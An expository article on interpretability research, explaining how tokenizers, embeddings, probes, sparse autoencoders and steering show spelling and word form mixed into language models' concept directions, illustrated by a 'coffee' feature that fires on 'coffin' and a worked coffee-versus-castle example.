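# Spelling and word form mixed into the concept representations of language models

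## Tokens, hidden states and labelled directions

Llama 3.1, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has an internal signal labelled "references to coffee" that also switches on for the word "coffin". In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) report finding this signal and suspect that it responds to the string "coff" and has little to do with the drink.

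A language model takes some text and computes how likely each possible next piece is. To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. The same lists encode both how a word is written (its first letter, its ending, its length, which word it is) and what it means. A researcher looking for a concept may therefore find a spelling, or a mixture of spelling and meaning, and the label they give it may not show which. Most of the evidence on this mixing comes from open models with up to 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), because outsiders can inspect those models. Applying these results to the largest commercial models is an extrapolation.

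### From text to tokens

Before a model receives any text, a separate program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. Most recent models use byte-pair encoding, according to *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025). To build the tokenizer, developers start from single characters, merge the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text into a new unit, and repeat this many thousands of times. The tokenizer then applies the same merges in the same order to new text and replaces each resulting unit with its number in the vocabulary.

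The ranking of merges determines where a word breaks. *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?* (Sato and Sasano, 2026) gives the example of a made-up word, "abcd". If the merge of b with c ranks above the merge of c with d, the word is split into "a" and "bcd"; if the order is reversed, it is split into "ab" and "cd". Common words mostly stay whole, while rarer ones break in places that don't match dictionary divisions. Llama 3.1's tokenizer splits "cappuccino" into several pieces, including "app", and every coffee-related signal that Ronge and colleagues checked and found active on the word was active only on "app". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an average of 3.94 characters per token in English text.

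The model receives the list of numbers. If "boat" is number 12,000 and "coat" is number 31,000, those numbers contain no information about the three letters the words share. In an example from *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), an ordinary model was asked how often the letter R occurs in "strawberry" and answered 2, while a version whose input also included the spelling of each token answered 3. This was only one question, so it proves little. A model could still learn spelling in principle. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) gives a short proof that, because the vocabulary is finite, a model could store the letter counts of every token in a lookup table and add them up.

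### Embeddings, layers and the unembedding

The model first replaces each token number with an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector) from a table that it learned in training. In the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. One part of the layer, attention, brings in information from earlier positions in the text. The other part works on each position separately.

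A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer. The word "bank" starts with the same embedding in "river bank" and "savings bank", but its hidden states diverge as attention adds information from the word before it.

After the last layer, the unembedding converts the final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. The model has another vector for every token in its vocabulary, and it takes the dot product of each one with the final hidden state (it multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and sums the results). In Llama 3 this produces about 128,000 scores. A standard formula, softmax, then turns the scores into probabilities.

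### Finding a direction

A hidden state of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and a direction is a line in that space along which someone can measure a quantity or raise and lower it. Researchers who look for directions assume that a model represents each property of its input as one direction, and that a hidden state is the sum of the few directions that apply at that moment, each multiplied by a strength. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) spell out this assumption in *The Geometry of Concepts*. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) acknowledge published counterexamples but keep the assumption as a useful framework, and the field takes roughly the same position.

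One way to find a direction is to train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states $h$ from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, and fits a vector $w$ so that

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h)$$

comes close to 1 for the texts with the property and close to 0 for the others. Here $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The fitted $w$ is the direction.

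The difference of means needs no fitting at all. The researcher averages the hidden states of the $n_+$ examples, averages those of the $n_-$ counterexamples, and subtracts:

$$v = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum h^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum h^{-}$$

A concept vector is a direction meant to represent a concept, and most concept vectors come from this subtraction. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used 7,417 labelled texts to make one for each of eight emotions, subtracting the average of the other seven from each emotion's average. Whatever differs on average between the two sets of texts ends up in $v$, including differences the researcher never thought about.

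Both methods need a concept to start from. A sparse autoencoder does without one. It is a network that learns to rewrite hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned list:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot h + c_i)$$

Each entry $i$ in the list is a feature. The vector $e_i$ and the number $c_i$ determine how strongly the feature responds to a hidden state, and ReLU sets negative results to zero. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's direction, which is used to rebuild the hidden state, and $b$ is a constant. Training brings the rebuilt state close to $h$, while a penalty or a hard limit keeps nearly all of the strengths $f_i$ at zero for any given token. He and colleagues trained 256 such networks on Llama 3.1 8B. The coffee feature comes from one of the smaller networks, which have about 32,000 features each, eight times the number of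 entries in the hidden state.

Each feature has two vectors, $e_i$ for reading and $d_i$ for writing. They are trained to work together but need not be the same.

### Where the labels come from

Features start out unlabelled. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) puts their number at 100,000 to 10 million per model, which is too many for people to label by hand, so another language model labels them.

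To label features, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran 10 million tokens of text through a model and recorded where and how strongly each feature switched on. For each feature they picked 40 snippets of 32 tokens, marked the tokens on which the feature was active, and had Llama 3.1 70B write a short description of the pattern. A scoring model, given only the description, then had to distinguish snippets that activate the feature from snippets that don't. At their prices, a million labels cost about $200.

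A feature's label depends heavily on which snippets the labelling model is given. These are commonly the snippets with the strongest activation, which Paulo and colleagues found often give precise labels that miss the rest of the feature's range. If a feature responds most to one word and more weakly to others that begin with the same letters, the top snippets may contain only that word, and the label will describe its meaning. Sampling from the whole range can produce labels that are too broad to be informative.

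In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers sorted the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2-9B, and between 45 and 51% of the features had labels that explained them adequately. This range is less certain than it looks, because each expert judged only about a hundred features by hand and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. One category of failure, "Missed Syntax", covered labels that leave out a shared piece of spelling, such as a common word part or ending. The experts' totals for this category were 70, 820 and 1,187 features, which are too far apart to give a usable estimate of how common the failure is. One expert remarked that spelling patterns were easier to overlook than patterns of meaning.

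In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) took 500 feature labels as concepts and had a language model write texts with and without each concept. They then tested how well various directions separated the two kinds of text, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features scored 0.695 on average at detecting the concept in their own label. When the researchers ignored the labels and chose the feature that best separated a set of training examples, the average rose to 0.917. So the autoencoder often had a feature that tracked the concept well, but the label was attached to a different one.

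Wu and colleagues complain that automatic labels lean towards single tokens and miss high-level abstractions. This complaint and the one in "Missed Syntax" can both be right, although they sound like opposites. A label that names one word can be too narrow for a feature that responds to a theme, and wrong for a feature that responds to a few letters of that word.

### Steering and ablation

Unlike reading a direction, an intervention deliberately changes a model's internals to see what effect the change has. The two simplest kinds of intervention work on one direction at a time.

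Steering changes the hidden state while the model runs by adding or subtracting a multiple of the direction, $h' = h + \alpha v$. Ronge and colleagues did this with a more reliable feature of Llama 3.1, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms". When they increased the feature, the model continued "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of the margarita it gave without steering.

A direction that detects a concept well may still steer a model badly. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, probes and differences of means were about equally good at detecting concepts (0.940 and 0.942). For steering, which a judge model scored from 0 to 2, the difference of means scored 0.239, features from sparse autoencoders 0.165 and the probe 0.098, while asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.894. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, have since used labelled data to choose and name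 the autoencoder features, which brought the features close to the benchmark's score for LoRA, a light form of retraining. Some of the features' earlier weakness evidently came from how they were chosen and named.

Ablation removes the part of a hidden state that lies along a chosen direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the new hidden state is $h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$, which has no component along $v$ and is otherwise unchanged. If the model then gets worse at a task, either the direction or something that overlaps with it mattered for that task. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), ablating a single direction for positive versus negative sentiment removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews.

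Khan and colleagues trained probes that received only a text's scores along their eight emotion directions. The probes distinguished positive from negative tweets with about 89% accuracy in one small model and 91% in another. Removing all eight directions from the models lowered accuracy by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than random removals of matched size did. A probe's accuracy measures how well information can be read from a hidden state, but the model may make little use of that information.

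### What a hidden state for "boat" has to hold

Each of these methods looks for one property at a time in a vector that encodes many. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses the word "boat" as an example. In meaning, a boat is a vehicle that floats on water, has sails or an engine, and generally carries people. But "boat" is also a lower-case English word, a singular noun that begins with b, looks like "coat" and rhymes with it. Most of these latter properties are form information, which covers how a word is written, including its letters, endings, length and capitals, as well as word identity, the fact that the word is "boat" and not "ship". The singular is partly form and partly meaning, since it affects the spelling (there is no s) and also indicates how many boats there are.

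To predict the next token, a model needs information about both a word's meaning and its form. After "the boat", "sank" is more likely than "barked" because of what boats are, and "is" is more likely than "are" because the noun is singular. If "boat" ends a line of rhyming verse, its sound affects how the next line will end. A text that has used "boat" three times will probably use the same word the fourth time, so the model needs a record of the exact word as well as its meaning.

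The unembedding is another reason for hidden states to carry information about word form. However abstract the processing in the middle layers becomes, the model must output a particular written form. The unembedding scores "boat", "Boat", "boats" and "ship" separately, although they are close in meaning, and training penalizes the model for favouring the wrong one.

So the two kinds of information share one vector, and a direction meant for one can also pick up the other. This is called entanglement. Li and colleagues found it when they compared countries with their capitals in the early hidden states of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The direction from Austria to Vienna should be parallel to the direction from Switzerland to Bern, but it wasn't, because these hidden states varied most along an axis that mainly represented word length, and "Switzerland" is a long word. After they filtered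 out such axes, the parallels were much clearer.

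## How models learn the spelling of tokens they never see spelled

Nothing in Gemma's input marks "Switzerland" as a long word, so the model must have learned the length, or something correlated with length, from the contexts in which tokens appear. The same is true of a token's letters. Researchers knew that token vectors encode these letters some years before they had a tested explanation of how models learn them.

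### Early probes of the embedding table

A token's spelling doesn't depend on the sentence around it, so the obvious place to look is the embedding. Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, built a probe that writes words out. Their SpellingBee is a small language model over characters. It receives the embedding $e$ of one token, with no surrounding text, and produces one letter at a time, each conditioned on the embedding and on the letters so far. For "cats" it computes

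$$P(c \mid e)\cdot P(a \mid e, c)\cdot P(t \mid e, c, a)\cdot P(s \mid e, c, a, t)$$

Itzhak and Levy trained the probe on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. The probe spelled 31.8% of the unseen tokens exactly when given embeddings from RoBERTa-Large, a model trained to fill in blanked-out words, and none when given random vectors.

Some of that success came from similar words in the training set, since a probe trained on "dog" can easily spell "dogs". When Itzhak and Levy removed every form of each test word from the training set, along with the 20 tokens closest to it in the embedding space, the score for RoBERTa-Large fell to 17.7%. This is the fairer measure, and it means the probe still spelled more than one token in six exactly right. With GloVe, an older table of word vectors with no layers on top, the probe scored at most 2% on whole words.

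Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, asked the easier question of whether a token contains a given letter. They trained one small neural network per letter on frozen embeddings. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they reported an average F1 score (which penalizes both misses and false alarms) of 93.7, compared with 48 for random embeddings.

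That headline figure is too high. Sato and Sasano note in a footnote that it matches only the letter z in Kaushal and Mahowald's letter-by-letter results, where the vowels score between 83 and 86. In their rerun, the probe on GPT-J reached 88.0% accuracy over all letters. Accuracy dropped to 84.0% when they matched the lengths of tokens with and without the letter, because long tokens contain more letters and a probe that detects only length will get some answers right. Chance is 50%, so 84% still leaves little doubt that the token representations encode which letters a token contains.

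### First-letter directions in GPT-J

These probes were multilayer neural networks, so they could detect letters in an embedding without finding a direction for any of them. In a post on the forum LessWrong, two researchers who sign as MW and JB tried linear probes on GPT-J's embeddings and got scores close to Kaushal and Mahowald's. They then concentrated on first letters because GPT-J can name a token's first letter in a single step, but when asked whether a token contains a given letter, it tends to answer yes whether or not the letter is there.

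Researchers trained 26 linear probes, one per letter, each giving a direction $w$ in a space of 4,096 dimensions. To predict a token's first letter, they picked the direction with the largest cosine similarity to the token's embedding (the dot product after scaling both vectors to length 1). This was right for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens made up only of letters. GPT-J itself, prompted with two worked examples, was right for 96.7%. The probes' score includes tokens they were trained on, so it is probably slightly too high.

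Next they changed the embedding and watched GPT-J's answer. For a token with embedding $e$ and the direction $w$ of its true first letter, they fed the model

$$e' = e - k\,\frac{e\cdot w}{w\cdot w}\,w$$

With $k=1$ this is ablation. Setting $k=2$ reflects the embedding to the other side, and larger values push it further away.

After ablation, GPT-J still named the right letter for about 94.5% of a sample of just over 1,000 tokens. This may be because most embeddings have a small positive component in the direction of their own first letter and small negative components in the other 25 letter directions. Setting the "M" component of " Meg" to zero therefore still leaves it larger than the other 25. Flipping the embedding made 25.2% of the answers wrong. MW and JB judged that a $k$ of around 5 worked best for preventing the model from identifying the first letter, but the threshold varied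 a lot, and GPT-J still answered C for " contact" even at $k = 29$.

Most of the wrong answers were later letters of the same token. At the smallest tested $k$ that changed an answer, GPT-J switched to the token's second letter 41.7% of the time, to the third 24.3% and to the fourth 10.7%. Only 13.7% of the switches went to a letter that isn't in the token. The same 26 directions therefore seem to encode the later letters too, but more weakly, so that these letters become the answer when the first is suppressed. Changing GPT-J's answer also took much larger pushes than changing the cosine rule's, up to about four times as large on average. GPT-J therefore seems to use these directions, or something that overlaps with them, along with some other source of first-letter information.

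MW and JB also checked whether the word's meaning survived by asking GPT-J to define 189 whole words. At $k=2$ the model gave the first letter of " hatred" as A, but up to $k=10$ it still defined the word as "a strong feeling of dislike or hostility". By $k=20$ the definition was circular, and by $k=40$ it was nonsense. Pushing far enough in any random direction has the same result, so this collapse isn't specific to the letter direction.

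Adding a letter was messier. Shifting a token's embedding toward a chosen wrong first letter, by about 0.6 times the typical distance between an embedding and the average embedding, made GPT-J report that letter in 94% of 300 trials, but it also changed some definitions. With V added, GPT-J defined "artisan" as a person who lives in a rural area and works in the fields. A shift half as large left the definitions intact but almost never changed the reported letter, while one twice as large nearly always changed the letter and ruined the definitions. First letter and meaning can therefore be separated to a useful degree in GPT-J's embeddings, but only within a limited range, and the test would miss a small change in meaning.

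### Whether later results contradict this

Hiraoka and Inui (2025) state in a footnote of *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* that a linear classifier could not extract character-level information from embeddings. Taken at face value, this contradicts what MW and JB found.

Most of the conflict comes from differences between the tasks. Hiraoka and Inui used a neural network to predict the letter at each of the first five positions, in tokens at least five letters long, from the embeddings of four newer models. It identified the first letter with over 80% accuracy for Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, but accuracy fell steadily with each later position. For Amber-6.7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, it did poorly even on the first letter. The two studies therefore agree that an embedding can strongly reflect a token's first letter, and MW and JB's headline result is only about that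 letter. It is also much easier to tell that a token contains an S than to tell which position the S is in.

Hiraoka and Inui give no scores for the linear classifier that failed, and more recent evidence goes against their footnote as a general claim. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) put common English words into a sentence that says only that the word, such as "cat", appears in it. They then trained linear probes on the hidden states at the word's tokens in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Guessing from the word's length and its unordered set of letters gets the first letter right 46% of the time and the last letter 55%. The probes reached about 97% and 86% on words they hadn't trained on, and they beat guessing in every model. About half of the improvement over guessing for first letters, and about 70% for last letters,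 was already present in the embedding.

One of those 16 models was Llama 3.1 8B, which is closely related to a model in which Hiraoka and Inui's linear classifier failed. The results may differ because Acharya and colleagues kept test words out of training but not the tokens that make up those words. A probe that had learned that the token "ing" ends in G would therefore succeed on any new word ending in that token. They acknowledge this and say that splitting the data by token would settle the question. Hiraoka and Inui tested single tokens that their probe had not seen in training. The evidence for linear directions looks solid for first letters but not for letters in the middle of a token.

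Hiraoka and Inui report a "breakthrough" partway through the network (a little before the middle in Llama 3 8B), after which their probes read letters at all positions almost perfectly. But they probed hidden states from just before the model writes the letter in question, and those states have to contain the letter because it is the model's next output.

Acharya and colleagues measured spelling information separately at the word's own tokens and at the answer position. Asking for a letter produced an extra signal at the answer position, mostly in the second half of the network. This signal grew with model size, but the information at the word's tokens didn't reliably grow. In the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, the answer position held less information about the last letter than the word's tokens did, while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it held more. The information at the word's tokens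 matters most for anyone looking for concepts, because it is there whether or not the text has anything to do with spelling.

Not every fact about form is stored that way. At the word's tokens, probes predicted exact length barely better than the set of letters alone did. At the answer position, after the model had been prompted for the length, they easily beat that baseline. The length axis in Gemma is compatible with this, because an axis can track length roughly without supporting an exact count.

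### Where the letters come from

To find the causes, Sato and Sasano trained small models from scratch and altered the training text or the tokenizer. Their main model has 12 layers and was trained on about 13 billion tokens of English web text. They then probed the embeddings for the presence of each letter, with token lengths matched, so chance is 50%. The model trained on ordinary text scored 66.7%, far below GPT-J, and the effects are correspondingly small. The table gives accuracies for three versions of the text, with and without a tokenizer that breaks words into pieces.

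| Training text | Pieces of words as tokens | Whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Each vocabulary item replaced by its own fixed random string | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| Every letter replaced at random each time it occurs | 58.2% | 50.0% |

The whole-word column is the easiest to interpret. Replacing every "she" with "wij" preserves grammar and sentence meaning and breaks only the link between a word's spelling and its function. The letter information vanished after this change, so a model that reads whole words evidently learns about letters only from that link.

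In the bottom row the text is noise, yet a model that reads pieces of words still learned something about letters, which must have come from the tokenizer. Suppose one piece ends in B and the next begins with C. The tokenizer didn't merge the B with the C, either because that merge ranks low or because other merges used those letters first. Letter pairs with low-ranking merges therefore appear at boundaries more often than pairs with high-ranking merges. A model trained to predict the next piece can learn these frequencies, which give it some information about which pieces share a first or last letter.

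Sato and Sasano tested this with a hand-built tokenizer whose vocabulary was every string of one to three letters and whose merges they shuffled. On random text, the probe scored 62.4%. Its score fell to 50.1% when they replaced the resulting tokens with random ones of the same length, which destroys the pattern at the boundaries. For tokens that begin a word, the probe detected the third letter, which is next to the boundary, with 90.6% accuracy, but it detected the first letter only at chance.

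Regularities in English spelling also let one piece of a word narrow down the letters in the next. Words rarely begin with "ck", for instance, and "tch" tends to follow a short vowel. To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano cut every word into three-letter pieces without using merges, so that "enterprise" became "ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Pieces from inside a word scored 80.3%, while pieces that open a word scored 50.1%, which is about chance. They attribute the gap to opening pieces having nothing before them to constrain their letters. This doesn't quite explain a score at chance, because the piece after "ent" should also help narrow down its letters. With an ordinary tokenizer, short opening pieces scored 75.3%. Sato and Sasano credit the 25-point rise to merges, but the ordinary tokenizer also produces a different set of pieces, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

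Larger models pick up such regularities too. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) compares how well models predict real words and illegal letter strings, using Pythia, an open model family with published snapshots from throughout training. The gap, corrected for the number of tokens, widened as training went on. In the 160-million-parameter model, a linear probe sorted real words, plausible invented words and illegal strings with 93% accuracy. Some of this may reflect how often particular pieces occur.

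Kaushal and Mahowald had proposed another route to learning spelling, through the many ways a tokenizer can split a word. In the GPT vocabulary, "dictionary" is a single token after a space but "d" plus "ictionary" without one. The plural after a space is "diction" plus "aries", and the misspelling "dicionary" becomes "d", "icion" and "ary". They estimated that a long word like this one, counting its inflections and typing errors, has over 200 tokenizations in a large sample of training text. Because these all appear in similar contexts, a model benefits from treating them as related, and their letters provide a general way to relate them, even for a split that never appeared in training.

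They tested the idea by training simple word vectors on text in which they had split some of the words at random. Splitting 5% of the words raised the letter probe's F1 from 63.2 to 66.0, while splitting half lowered it to 62.3. The effect is small, and the vectors are far simpler than a language model, so the result supports the idea but doesn't show how much this mechanism contributes in practice.

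The remaining clues to a token's spelling come from grammar and meaning. About 12% of English words contain a Y, but 85% of adverbs do, so any evidence that a token is an adverb is also evidence about its letters. Kaushal and Mahowald gave a probe only a token's likely part of speech and type of name. It scored 61, compared with 50 for the control, and did best on S and Y. Sato and Sasano instead removed inflections such as "-s" and "-ed" from the training text of the whole-word model. Accuracy fell from 61.2% to 58.2%, and to 57.3% when they also removed endings such as "-ly" and "-tion".

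As examples of the link between spelling and meaning, Sato and Sasano point to word families such as "slip", "slide" and "slope", or "grab", "grasp" and "grip", which share both letters and sense. They split the probe's data so that training and test tokens never had the same letter just before the target letter, and accuracy fell to 57.3%. They take this drop as the contribution of meaning. But the split also prevents the probe from using some words ending in "-ly" to predict the Y in others, so the drop must include some of the effect of grammar.

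### Prefixes, roots and suffixes

If grammar and meaning bring letters into the vectors, models should be better at the strings that carry grammar and meaning. Ciaccio, Sartor and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond the Spelling Miracle* on four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters. They briefly trained each model further on about 5,000 yes-or-no questions drawn from 200 words, then asked over a million new questions, such as whether "dislike" begins with "dis". They excluded questions where the string was already a token of the word, because the tokenization alone gives the answer. Models with random starting weights did no better than giving the same answer every time, so the extra training had taught the format of the task and not the spelling.

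In the largest model, roots in the middle of a word had an F1 of 0.91, against 0.76 for meaningless strings in the same position. Suffixes reached 0.90, against 0.86 for other word endings. Prefixes had no advantage (0.95 against 0.96), because the model recognized nearly all word beginnings. Position made a large difference even for single letters, which had an F1 of 0.97 at the start of simple words, 0.77 in the middle and 0.79 at the end. The same first-letter advantage appeared in the probe results.

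The order in which the models learned fits the explanation from grammar. No model showed any spelling ability until between 64 million and 1 billion tokens of training. Recognition of suffixes then improved first and soon levelled off, while recognition of word beginnings and of meaningless strings in the middle of words kept improving long afterwards in all but the smallest model. All four models also recognized "-er" better as a suffix, as in "faster", than as the ending of a word like "corner", a difference that must come from its grammatical role because the letters are the same.

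Suffixes make it hard to separate form from meaning because the endings that models represent best also mark grammar. A direction that picks out words ending in "-ly" will also pick out adverbs, even if researchers want it to capture only spelling.

### Adding the spelling by hand

Itzhak and Levy tested whether a model would do better if it had spelling information from the start. They trained an embedding table until a new probe could spell 93.5% of held-out tokens from it, then started training RoBERTa-Large from that table. Within 1,000 steps, the model's validation loss (the error in predicting held-out text) was nearly the same as that of a model started without the spelling information, and after that the two losses never differed by more than 0.01. They concluded that a model quickly learns whatever spelling it needs.

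*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* reports a gain from a different design, which supplies the spelling permanently, so that training can't overwrite it. The embedding of a token $t$ becomes

$$e_{\text{bee}}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(e_{\text{tok}}(t) + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\sum_{i=1}^{16} R_i\, e_{b_i}\Big)$$

Here $e_{\text{tok}}$ is the usual learned vector and $b_1, \dots, b_{16}$ are the token's first 16 bytes (for English, its letters). Each of the 256 possible bytes has its own learned vector, the rotation $R_i$ encodes the byte's position in the token, and $\alpha$ keeps the two halves at a similar size.

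In a model with 918 million parameters, this lowered the test loss from 2.912 to 2.897. Across a range of smaller models, the improvement was equivalent to about 8% of the training compute. Accuracy at counting letters rose from 12.6% to 27.4%. Scores also rose on 16 of 19 general benchmarks, including a set of science questions (67.6% to 71.6%), although several of the other scores were so close to zero or to chance that the changes mean little.

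One of the paper's checks weakens the conclusion that knowing how words are written helps a model with much more than spelling. When the researchers shuffled the table so that each token received another token's spelling, the loss was 2.901, which preserved almost three quarters of the gain. Most of the benefit must come from something other than correct letters, perhaps from giving every token an extra code assembled from shared parts. Correct spelling accounts for only about 0.004 of the reduction in loss, but that gain came on ordinary text, not on questions about letters.

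## What it means for form and meaning to be entangled

Form and meaning are entangled when the direction used to read a word's meaning from a hidden state also responds to its letters, or when moving the hidden state along that direction also changes how the letters are represented. A hidden state can hold both the letters and the meaning of "coffee" without this entanglement.

### Coffee, tea and castles

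Suppose, for the sake of a small example, that a hidden state records only two facts about a word:

$$h = m\,u + 2s\,w$$

The directions $u$ and $w$ have length 1 and are at right angles. The number $m$ is 1 if the word relates to coffee and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if the word starts with c and 0 otherwise. Because of the factor of 2, the first letter affects the vector twice as much as the meaning does.

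A researcher wants a concept vector for coffee. As examples they choose "coffee", "cappuccino", "café", "cup" and "tea", and as counterexamples "castle", "river", "window", "garden" and "stone". All five examples have $m=1$ and four of them start with c, so their average is $u + 1.6w$. One counterexample starts with c, so the counterexamples average $0.4w$. Subtracting gives

$$v = u + 1.2\,w$$

The cosine between $v$ and $u$ is $1/\sqrt{1+1.2^2} \approx 0.64$, and the cosine between $v$ and $w$ is 0.77, so the "coffee" vector is closer to the letter direction than to the coffee direction. The table gives the dot product of four words' hidden states with each direction.

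| Word | About coffee? | Starts with c? | Along $u$ | Along $v$ | Along $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | yes | yes | 1 | 3.4 | 2 |
| tea | yes | no | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| castle | no | yes | 0 | 2.4 | 2 |
| river | no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this vector, a castle has more to do with coffee than tea does.

Balancing the first letters fixes this. If the researcher replaces "river", "window" and "garden" with "candle", "cloud" and "carpet", four of the five counterexamples start with c, as do four of the five examples. The $1.6w$ in both averages then cancels, so their difference is exactly $u$, and "castle" scores 0 while "tea" scores 1. Replacing "cappuccino", "café" and "cup" with "espresso", "latte" and "mocha" in the original lists works equally well, because only the proportions have to match. The hidden states were the same throughout, so the error came entirely from the choice of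 words.

### Reading and moving

To define this exactly, let $A$ be the property that a direction $v$ is meant to represent and $B$ some other property. Hold $A$ fixed at a value $a$ and compare words that have $B$ with words that lack it:

$$\Delta_B = \mathbb{E}[\,v\cdot h \mid A=a,\,B=1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,v\cdot h \mid A=a,\,B=0\,]$$

If $\Delta_B$ isn't zero, $v$ is entangled with $B$ for reading. In the example, $\Delta_B$ is 2.4 both for words about coffee and for other words, while being about coffee adds only 1.0. In a real model, $\Delta_B$ will almost never be exactly zero, so its size relative to the effect of $A$ matters more than whether it is zero.

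*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024), a paper on image models, uses a stricter definition, under which a concept vector is entangled with a second concept only if every input that has the second concept scores higher than every input that lacks it. The coffee vector meets this definition, since all five c-words score at least 2.4 and everything else scores 1.0 or less. It detects the letter c perfectly but coffee poorly. Few real vectors separate examples that cleanly, even for the concept they were built for, so the definition based on averages is more useful in practice.

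Entanglement for moving concerns the effects of steering with $v$. Adding $v$ once to the hidden state for "river" gives it as much of $u$ as any coffee word has, and 60% as much of $w$ as any c-word has. If later layers use $w$ to predict the next word, the model will be more likely to produce words that start with c.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, calls two directions entangled whenever they are not at right angles. This geometric definition is easy to check, but it ignores what later layers do with the vector. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and looked for these properties in the features of sparse autoencoders on two small models. Most features predicted only one of the four properties, but steering the feature that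 best tracked each property also changed the others. The intended change divided by the sum of the unintended changes averaged between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model and the autoencoder, so the side effects together were larger on average than the intended effect.

That ratio may overstate how noticeable the side effects are in use, because its denominator adds up many small changes. But the side effects were real. Steering two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so interference between features didn't cause the side effects. A direction that looks clean when used to read a feature can still have side effects when used to steer, so reading and steering need separate tests.

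Both parts of the definition rely on the assumption that a model represents each property as one direction. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) lists exceptions, including quantities that vary along a curve and concepts that take up several dimensions.

### What doesn't count as entanglement

The $u$ column of the table shows a hidden state that contains both kinds of information but keeps them separable. Reading along $u$ gives the right answer about coffee whatever the first letter is. Recovering letters from a hidden state with a probe therefore shows only that the state contains them, not that they are entangled with meaning. GPT-J's embeddings come close to this case, because first letters and meanings are separable in them within limits.

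A correlation in the language can look like entanglement too. Most English words that end in "-ness" are abstract nouns, so a direction that responds only to abstractness will give most of them high scores. Comparing the concrete nouns "harness" and "saddle", and the abstract nouns "kindness" and "mercy", would test whether the direction also responds to the ending. If the two words in each pair score about the same, it doesn't. The correlation determines how many words belong in each row of the table, while entanglement concerns the scores within the rows.

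The $w$ column shows a direction that responds to only one property but can be mislabeled. Someone who sees that "coffee" and "cappuccino" score high along $w$ might label it "coffee", and renaming it "starts with c" corrects the label. Llama's coffin feature could be a similar case if the string "coff" alone activates it. If the concept of the drink also adds to the activation, the feature is entangled, and renaming it won't make it usable as a detector of coffee.

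*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) found that rewording a sentence in the same language preserved much of the set of active features in Gemma-3-27B (an average overlap of 0.63, where 1 means identical sets). This suggests that many features follow meaning, but a result about features as a group doesn't show that any particular feature's label is correct.

### Correlated text and crowded vectors

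Entanglement has at least four sources: properties that occur together in the training text, too many directions for the available dimensions, example sets that differ in form, and learned dictionaries that merge properties. The first two affect the model itself, and the last two arise when researchers look for directions.

Nicolson and colleagues used computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes to show how correlations in training data affect concept vectors. When every combination of colour and shape was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the vectors became slightly similar, and when red and triangle always occurred together, they were nearly identical. In the case where only triangles could be red, red scored high on a standard test of which concepts a classifier relies on to recognize "striped triangles",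 a class that has nothing to do with colour. The classifier recognized all 2,374 pictures of striped triangles in the test set, so it probably wasn't using red. The score was high because the "red" vector also partly represented "triangle".

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a reason why such overlap can be useful in text. They trained a small network to compress lists of the words in a passage, drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000, into 1,000 or fewer dimensions and then rebuild the lists. Words that tend to occur together, such as "December" and "Christmas", got overlapping directions, so the presence of one helped the network rebuild the other. Overlap between an ending such as "-ly" and the grammar of adverbs could help in the same way, but that is an extrapolation, because the network treated each word as a unit and had no access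 to spelling.

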